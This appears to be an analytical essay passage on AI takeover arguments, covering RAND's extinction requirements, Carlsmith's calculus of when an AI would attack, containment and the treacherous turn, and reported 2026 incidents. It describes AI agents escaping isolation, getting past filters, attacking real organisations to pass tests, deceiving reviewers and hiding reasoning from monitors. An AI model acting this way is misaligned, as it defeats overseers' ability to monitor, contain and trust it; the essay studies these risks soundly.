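He was less convincing when he said he saw no reason why ordinary training would teach an AI to manipulate people. Wiblin's introduction to Christiano's lectures describes models that increasingly lie to people and even manipulate them because this gets higher scores. That is much less than leading an army would require, but it means developers can produce the skill without intending to.

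Fodor's obstacles also slow the defenders down. Vaccines need trials, and someone has to manufacture and install the air filters. They therefore favour whichever side has less physical work to do, and an attacker who can strike by surprise may have less to do than defenders who must protect everyone. The obstacles help defenders most when the attacker has to build an industrial base where others can see it.

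Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025), in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, asked how AI could cause human extinction. They considered nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate damage to the climate. Extinction would be extremely hard to bring about by any of these means, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. A disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 survivors. But the researchers couldn't rule extinction out. They concluded that an AI would need four things:

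1. the aim of causing extinction;
2. access to important physical systems that computers control;
3. the ability to keep itself running without people to maintain it;
4. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't discover the plan.

An attacker must meet all of these requirements, so defenders could stop it by keeping it from meeting any one of them. They would probably have time to try, since the RAND researchers expected an extinction threat to develop slowly enough for people to notice and respond.

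Taking over is easier than killing everyone in one important respect, because the AI wouldn't need to run an economy without people. It could leave most of them alive to maintain its power stations and chip factories. It would need to control them, though, which makes persuasion and force more important. The RAND study therefore gives good reason to doubt that an AI could quickly kill everyone, but less reason to doubt that it could take over.

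Time to respond also helps only if someone acts. Shapira questioned the security entrepreneur Zack Korman about this in an October 2026 debate, *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*. Korman thinks security failures will give people many chances to learn and fight back. If OpenAI lost control of its systems, he suggested, another company might notice and the president could order a drone strike on the data centre. Shapira replied that he couldn't see who had the "big red button" for all the AI companies. The Hugging Face attack gives each of them some support, since the victim noticed the break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

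### Keeping aligned AI ahead

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, has proposed a way to maintain the defenders' advantage. As Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it, people would use AI to monitor and control other AI, and aligned systems would use their lead over misaligned ones to keep them from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. Barak doesn't claim that this is happening, and he thinks people would quickly lose control on the current path.

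His proposal doesn't require every AI to be aligned. In comments on his earlier essay *Six thoughts on AI safety*, he described a world in which some AI systems are aligned and a fraction, which he hoped would be very small, are not. He argued that people in such a world would always need some ability to detect bad behaviour. One reader objected that his case for surviving a misaligned superintelligence left out a lot.

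Barak (2026) also wants many companies to keep competing. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he worries about measures that give more control to a "good" AI, reduce competition among AI companies or restrict advanced AI to a select few. He accepts some restrictions for safety, but wants them to target specific, measurable risks. He and Buterin thus agree that concentrating AI in one trusted project could remove the defenders people would need if that project proved untrustworthy.

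Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent for its type but thinks it shows that "The Plan is No Plan". As he reads it, developers would gradually improve today's alignment and monitoring methods and hope for the best. Even that would require a limit on how fast AI progresses, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

A fixed delay puts careful developers further behind when capability grows faster. Suppose making a new AI trustworthy takes three months longer than just releasing it. The careful developers' systems are then 84% as capable as the careless developers' if capability doubles every year, but only 12.5% as capable if it doubles every month. Barak's aligned systems could still stay ahead if careful developers had much more computing power, or if safety work sped up too.

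Mowshowitz's criticism is therefore serious. It shows that the proposal would require competing companies to accept a common limit on the pace of progress, or governments to impose one, but not that the proposal is wrong. Such a limit fits awkwardly with Barak's preference for narrow restrictions, because it would affect every leading developer before anyone could measure the danger precisely. Mowshowitz thinks every other plan is at least as doomed as this one, except not building superintelligence.

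### Whether an attack would be worth it

Defenders don't need to be sure of winning, because an AI that expects to lose may not attack, much as an employee who expects to be caught may not steal from her company. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) also considers how much the AI wants what a takeover would bring.

Leave aside the AI's reluctance to lie or kill on the way. If p is its chance of success, S the value it places on success, F the value of failure and C the value of cooperating, it attempts a takeover only when

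pS + (1 − p)F > C.

In other words, p must be greater than (C − F)/(S − F). The table shows the result when success is worth 100.

| Value of cooperating | Value of failure | Chance of success must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 60% |
| 60 | −50 | 73% |
| 60 | 55 | 11% |
| 5 | 0 | 5% |
| 5 | −50 | 37% |

An AI that benefits from cooperating would attack only if it had good odds of winning. One that expects developers to retrain it or shut it down may value cooperation so little that it would attack with a one-in-ten chance. Defences that leave an attacker those odds could therefore deter the first AI but not the second.

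The third row shows a weakness in Buterin's hope that partial failure would be a deterrent. If an attack fails but the survivors can't punish the AI, it ends up almost as well off as before. Failure is then worth 55, compared with 60 for cooperating, so even an 11% chance of success makes an attack worthwhile. People deter an AI by being able to hurt it or deprive it of something afterwards, and survival alone doesn't give them that ability.

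Defenders can also make takeover less attractive to an AI. Carlsmith points out that someone who would gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom if it were handed to them might not want it if they had to bomb it to ruins first. Similarly, an AI that needs allies with different goals has to share what it wins. If sharing reduces the value of success from 100 to 70, while cooperating instead is still worth 60 and failure 0, the AI needs a success chance above 86% for takeover to be worth attempting. But the allies might improve its chances enough to make up for this.

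These calculations hardly matter for the AI in the classic argument, which could take over very easily and would almost certainly succeed. Carlsmith adds that such an AI would have so many routes to power that it could choose one its inhibitions didn't rule out. He suspects that many sceptics' underlying doubt is whether any AI would be this powerful, and that they would worry much more if they accepted that it would. Defenders with comparable AI make such dominance less plausible, even if they can't guarantee victory. As they close off routes to power, the attacker's inhibitions and fear of failure carry more weight in its decision.

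Barnett argues more broadly that AI systems are unlikely to attack because they could do better through trade. War uses up resources and might end in defeat, so rational opponents usually gain by settling. An AI with unusual goals could become very rich legally and buy whatever it wanted. He argues that human weakness doesn't necessarily make war more tempting, because people who pose no threat aren't worth the trouble of defeating. He adds that people already live among others who don't fully share their values, yet violent attempts to seize the world are much rarer than one would expect if different values were enough to cause them.

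In the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, one commenter replied to Barnett that Carlsmith's framework already covers these downsides, because a takeover that would use a lot of resources or might fail isn't very easy or very likely to succeed. So Barnett is disputing the classic argument's assumption that the downsides would be tiny, rather than identifying one it omits.

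How well trade protects people depends on what they own and how much it would cost to take. Suppose that an AI wants only wealth and is certain to win a war against humans, who own a tenth of the world's wealth while the AI owns the rest. Suppose also that neither side could gain from trade. The AI should attack if the war would cost less than a tenth of all wealth, and leave people alone if it would cost more. Strong defences therefore make peaceful cooperation more likely by raising the cost of war. Trade gives the AI another reason to keep the peace, but only if people can supply something it couldn't get more cheaply by itself.

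Barnett expects AI systems to inherit human laws, so that people keep their property and many of their rights even after they become relatively powerless. One critic answered that groups with enough power have often overthrown the laws they lived under, as the general Sulla did in Rome. Barnett agrees that revolutions are a reasonable comparison, and thinks the danger may be significantly greater in the very long run. He is also less troubled than most writers by a lawful transfer of power, in which AI systems gradually acquire almost all the world's wealth without cheating or killing anyone. Such a transfer would still be an AI takeover if people could no longer reverse it.

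## Whether containment is left out

The defences that Buterin and Kokotajlo argue about would protect people from an AI system that has already escaped. Containment comes earlier, while the system still runs on its developer's computers, and critics often say that takeover stories leave this stage out. They argue that nobody would build an enormously powerful machine and put it in charge of anything important without first finding out how it behaves.

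### The objection from testing

Steven Pinker argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that the scenarios contradict themselves, because they need people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI and stupid enough to give it control of the world untested. The writer Phil Torres answered with a long critique of the book's chapter on existential threats. In a passage reproduced in *critique of existential threats chapter in enlightenment now*, he accuses Pinker of attacking straw men and ignoring the strongest versions of the argument. Pinker kept his view, writing in 2023 that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and keep "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes the remark with broad approval.

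In September 2026 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He stood by his view that most of the scenarios are preposterous, including one in which an AI that makes paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. But according to a Chinese news report on the letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't foreseen how recklessly AI companies would release their products. He takes cyberattacks, bioterrorism and poorly restrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering backed by independent oversight and human control.

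Pinker's admission weakens his earlier objection, which was a claim about how people behave. If companies have been more reckless than he expected, he can't count on ordinary prudence to stop them from deploying a dangerous system. His recommendations for how developers should act don't rebut a takeover argument, which is about what they will do.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander first answers a different argument of Pinker's, that it is a mistake to treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep growing. Pinker thinks any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observing it and experimenting. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 in every way, and that one common factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores. He claims only that this improvement will eventually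 make AI more intelligent than humans.

If he is right, developers will have to contain more and more capable systems. Pinker's remark about experiments is more relevant to whether they can than his remark about intelligence. A system that had to experiment to learn how the outside world works would learn slowly inside a sealed room. But developers don't seal today's systems in, and they start by training them on much of the public internet.

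Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, develop the objection further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that organisations hand over important decisions in stages, after a system has proved reliable on smaller ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible may ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips if it takes the order literally. Its owner will then switch it off long before anyone considers letting it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect careless companies to fall behind in the market, as self-driving car companies with poor safety records did.

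This is a good account of how clumsy or over-literal systems would fail. It is less convincing for a system that passes its tests because it recognises them as tests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this possibility, but regard deception as an engineering problem that developers already test for and that better AI will also help them detect.

Testing is much better at ruling out common failures than rare ones. If a developer runs 1,000 realistic tests and sees no serious failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, because

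(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A system that people use a million times a day could therefore still fail 3,000 times a day. Staged adoption works well for a delivery robot, because the company would soon notice and fix the fault, but it works less well when nobody can undo the failure. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which many takeover writers deny.

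### Neglected, abandoned or defeated

Takeover writers give three different answers when someone asks about containment:

1. Neglect. Developers won't seriously try to contain the system.
2. Abandonment. Developers will contain it at first, then loosen their grip because competitors are gaining on them.
3. Defeat. Developers will do their best, and the system will get out anyway.

A scenario can claim that developers neglect containment, that pressure makes them abandon it, or that the AI is able to defeat it. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, a company that gives its models unrestricted internet access hasn't made a determined effort to contain them, so its conduct doesn't show that such an effort would fail.

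Bostrom mainly argues that containment would be defeated, and *Superintelligence* answers the objection that Pinker raised four years later. Its eighth chapter imagines decades in which AI comes to drive trains and cars and to run robots in factories and homes. The early systems cause accidents and the smarter ones cause fewer, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A project then builds a system that could become superintelligent, tests it in a closed environment and finds that it behaves very well. The tests are misleading because a system with the wrong goals, if it is clever enough to know that people are watching, behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to win. Bostrom calls this change a treacherous turn.

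Bostrom's ninth chapter describes ways to limit what a system can do. Developers can isolate it physically, restrict what it can communicate, keep it weak or ignorant, arrange its surroundings so that it benefits from behaving well, or set alarms that shut the project down. Each has a drawback. A system that nobody can talk to is useless, and anyone who reads its answers might be persuaded by them. Keeping it ignorant makes it less dangerous but also less helpful, and a clever system may work out much of what its developers have withheld. Alarms catch only what their designers thought of. Bostrom concludes that these measures can help for a while, but that developers eventually have to get the system's goals right.

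These arguments are strongest when the system is a superintelligence. A system about as clever as its guards might well stay confined for years, and the items on Bostrom's list would then be useful precautions. The treacherous turn is also hard to test, because one would expect both a safe system and a patient dangerous one to behave well. But patience takes ability, so weaker systems with the same faults should often misbehave first, as critics of the Sable story expect, and give developers a warning. Narayanan and Kapoor's hopes depend on such warnings, and developers got several in 2026.

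Ajeya Cotra's 2022 report, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, explicitly assumes weak precautions. In its scenario, a company named Magma trains a model named Alex on a huge variety of computer tasks and rewards it when human reviewers like the results. Cotra assumes that Magma is racing to build powerful AI, that this kind of training is enough to produce a system that can do scientific research, and that Magma's safety work consists mostly of discouraging the bad behaviour its staff notice. Alex learns how its own training works and does whatever earns approval. This sometimes means deceiving the reviewers, because they occasionally reward a pleasing falsehood over an unwelcome truth. Magma then runs many copies of Alex as researchers. They make discoveries faster than people can follow, and Alex soon no longer needs anyone's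 approval.

Cotra's conclusion begins with the condition "Without specific countermeasures", and quoting it without those words turns the condition into a hidden premise. Because the claim is conditional, calling Magma careless doesn't refute it. A critic has to argue either that real companies will do more than Magma does or that Magma's precautions would be enough. Magma also isn't careless in the ordinary sense, since it tests Alex and penalises it for misbehaving. Cotra argues that these obvious precautions may teach a model to avoid getting caught. She discusses further measures that might work, such as examining what goes on inside a model, and her conclusion doesn't cover a company that uses them successfully.

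### Giving access because it pays

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay in a MIRI series whose authors speak only for themselves, describes containment as both neglected and abandoned. It argues that powerful AI won't need to seize the power grid or the financial system, because people will eagerly give it control of them. Safety researchers once debated how tightly developers would confine an advanced system. Some expected a machine with no network connection and a single text channel to a few trusted staff, and hardly anyone expected a developer to give its model open access to the internet. Developers now routinely let models write and run code with little supervision, and customers rush to connect each new model to their tools and databases.

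Companies give AI systems control of their operations because it works. In 2016 Google used an AI system from DeepMind to cut the energy it used to cool its servers by 40%. Such improvements soon become standard, and nobody wants to go back. Companies also tend to buy the best system they can afford. The essay concludes that the first system powerful enough to threaten humanity will probably be one that already runs large parts of the economy. Like Critch, it predicts that cautious firms will lose out to less cautious ones.

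The essay also doubts that people would take back control from AI. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government briefly considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics protested that this would waste tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover settled for a minute of voluntary dimming. Switching off AI in an emergency would be far more disruptive, and, as in Christiano's account of a shutdown, people might not agree that there was an emergency. The essay adds that going back would do more harm with every generation. If AI lets a hospital save two hundred patients a week instead of one hundred, removing it would mean letting a hundred more people die each week.

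The hospital example is less decisive than it looks, because the hospital could go back to an older AI instead of giving up AI altogether. Suppose that last year's model would save 180 patients a week. Going back to it would mean twenty more deaths a week, compared with a hundred more if the hospital used no AI. That is still terrible, but it is a much easier decision if the new model has started to behave strangely. MIRI's essay observes that AI makes it cheaper to switch software, which would help a customer get rid of a dangerous system as well as adopt one. Going back doesn't help if last year's model has the same fault, or if nobody notices the problem. Customers can also limit an AI's access. A hospital can let an AI read scans without letting it order drugs, and a bank can let one suggest payments without letting it send them.

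Profit also gives Narayanan and Kapoor their reason for optimism, since customers want systems that follow instructions. Both sides can be right about different jobs. A company will grant an AI access early and check little when the worst result is a bad advertisement, but it loses a great deal if an AI wrecks a power station, and regulators will investigate. The essay's conclusion therefore depends on access to enough low-stakes systems adding up to power over high-stakes ones, which it doesn't try to show. It also deliberately leaves aside how a system would acquire harmful goals and build an independent base, so it supports only the step where the AI gets an opportunity.

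Some of the best testimony about competitive pressure comes from people who work under it. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about automated AI research, which the blog thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and that the world lacks the tools to slow it together. They asked the US government to help develop such tools, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

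This shows that insiders feel the pressure, which is some evidence that companies would abandon containment. But a company can refuse to slow its research and still contain its models tightly. The two conflict when containment takes time, for example when staff must thoroughly check a test environment before using it.

### What loss of control would take

*International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control as depending on what an AI system is able to do, whether it tends to use those abilities against the people in charge of it, and whether its deployment setting gives it the opportunity. Containment mostly affects the setting. A developer can prevent a disaster by denying a system access, without changing its abilities or goals.

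A system with a harmful tendency can do little without the skill and access to act on it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. The chatbot was misaligned, but it had neither the skill nor the access to carry out its threats. It is unclear whether such behaviour foreshadows anything worse.

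The three conditions may not be independent, however. There is early evidence that more capable AI systems are more likely to exploit the feedback people use to train them, so the harmful tendency may become more common as ability grows. If *Takeover Not Required* is correct about customers, access also grows with ability. Multiplying three fixed probabilities would then give too low an estimate for the most capable systems.

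### The incidents of 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, some as early as April. According to Anadolu Agency, the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and harmful software published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The models believed they were in a simulation because the test instructions described one, but an outside contractor had left them connected to the internet. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* quotes Mythos's private reasoning as it began its attack: "I'm fairly confident that it's a simulated internet".

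Everyone relied on isolation that wasn't there, and Anthropic hadn't made sure that it was. None of the three answers quite fits this case, because nothing defeated Anthropic's containment, and the company hadn't decided against containment or given it up under pressure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, comes close to admitting that the summer's incidents were avoidable, and says that a slower pace would free more effort for running such tests properly.

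The models' mistaken belief makes their behaviour less sinister, but it is a poor safeguard. A model that attacks freely whenever it thinks nothing is real will also attack real targets that it mistakes for simulated ones. Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence of what a model will do elsewhere if the model can't tell a simulation from the real world, or wrongly thinks it can.

Hindustan Times reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, unintentionally launched an attack while testing a frontier model. Of the 122 runs that the institute counted, 10 (about 8%) included actions it hadn't authorized. The institute had deliberately switched off the model's safeguards, as testers often do to find out what a model is capable of, so the figure can't be applied to the version that customers use. One of the barriers that held was the human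 maintainer of a software project, who refused the malicious code that the model offered.

| Case | How the barrier was lost | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, disclosed in July | A contractor left the models online by mistake | Anthropic paused some of its tests and training |
| AI Security Institute's 122 runs | Testers switched the safeguards off on purpose | A maintainer refused the malicious code |
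| Hugging Face, July | Agents found ways out of their isolation | Hugging Face shut the agents out |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | An agent got past a filter on internet access | OpenAI stopped the run |

None of these was a takeover attempt, because no system sought lasting control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test, though they had recognized it as a real company. That makes their attack more alarming than the one by Mythos, which treated its own attack as an exercise. The AI Security Institute's model made an offer that one careful person could turn down. In each case, people ended the incident with ordinary measures once they knew about it.

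The cases support the idea that clumsy misbehaviour comes before the capable kind. They also show a weakness in the objection that nobody would put an untested AI in control, because all four happened during testing or training, before anyone had put the systems in charge of anything. To find out whether a model can break into computers, testers have to give it tools and something to attack, and they often have to remove its safeguards as well. Developers therefore need containment during testing, and it needs to be most careful when they are testing for the most dangerous abilities.

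The 2026 models also gave developers a reason to worry about monitoring. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and staff read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can keep its thinking out of this text far better than earlier models, according to Hindustan Times. It reasons openly in coding tests but hides much of its thinking in tests of whether it will do something destructive, most of all when it knows that someone is watching. Tomek Korbak, who works on safety at OpenAI, says he is "deeply worried" by the trend. Monitoring may gradually become less useful as the models improve, even though nobody has removed it and no model has broken through it in a single escape.

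OpenAI is trying to make up for this by training models to confess. A model earns one reward for completing a task and a separate one for reporting truthfully how it did so. In tests, the confessions were overwhelmingly truthful, even from models that had broken the rules. This training should help with systems that cheat to get a high score, since confessing doesn't reduce their reward for the task. It would help less with a system whose goal was to gain power later, because confessing would ruin its chances of doing so.

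### Pauses in training

The incidents also led developers to stop some of their most valuable work. According to Axios, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

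OpenAI's September pause was much wider. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Press Trust of India reported this as the cause, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Days later, OpenAI announced it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns, as Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. Reuters reported that the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

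Other companies also limited access to their models. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, although he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Google released its new Gemini model to a restricted group because of safety concerns, according to a Guardian report that Shapira lists.

These decisions are hard to reconcile with the strongest claim of neglect, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect them. A developer tested a model, found that it overstepped its permissions and kept it off the market. Companies also accepted some disadvantage in a race that they all say is intense. But the August pause lasted two weeks, only about 12% of a four-month lead, so it doesn't show what a company would do if safety required it to stop for half a year while a competitor continued. Each company also acted after something had gone wrong.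 This is reasonable when people can repair the failure, and it has made most engineering safer, but it gives no protection against a first failure that people can't recover from.

### Since October 2026

Governments have become more involved but have not yet taken over containment. At the White House at the end of September, leading AI companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In a discussion with Shapira, the journalist Robert Wright described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves and coordinate. The Federal Trade Commission began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic at about the same time, though Wright guessed that little would come of it. In early October, thezvi welcomed the appointment of Jay Clayton to lead a new government task force on AI in *AI #189*. The post also mentions further reports of misalignment from OpenAI and the firing of three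 of its safety employees. Staff departures can matter as much as company promises, because barriers such as monitoring depend on staff who are free to raise an alarm.

The argument has since turned to whether a careful company should stop even if nobody else does. Alexander thinks it shouldn't. He supports a global pause but expects it probably won't happen, and he believes many of humanity's chances lie in worlds where careful companies make the best of a race. He argues that if those companies stopped alone, or their most worried employees resigned, the race would go on with less careful people in charge. thezvi replies in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to carry on, and that people who resign from leading companies and raise the alarm obviously have an effect.

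Alexander and his opponents disagree partly about what a company would achieve by stopping development. Alexander takes competitive pressure as given and asks which developers should lead when the dangerous systems arrive. His opponents hope that a company that stopped would weaken the pressure on the rest by showing that its fears were sincere. Alexander's argument also requires careful companies to contain their systems substantially better than their competitors would, and he can't take that for granted after the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.
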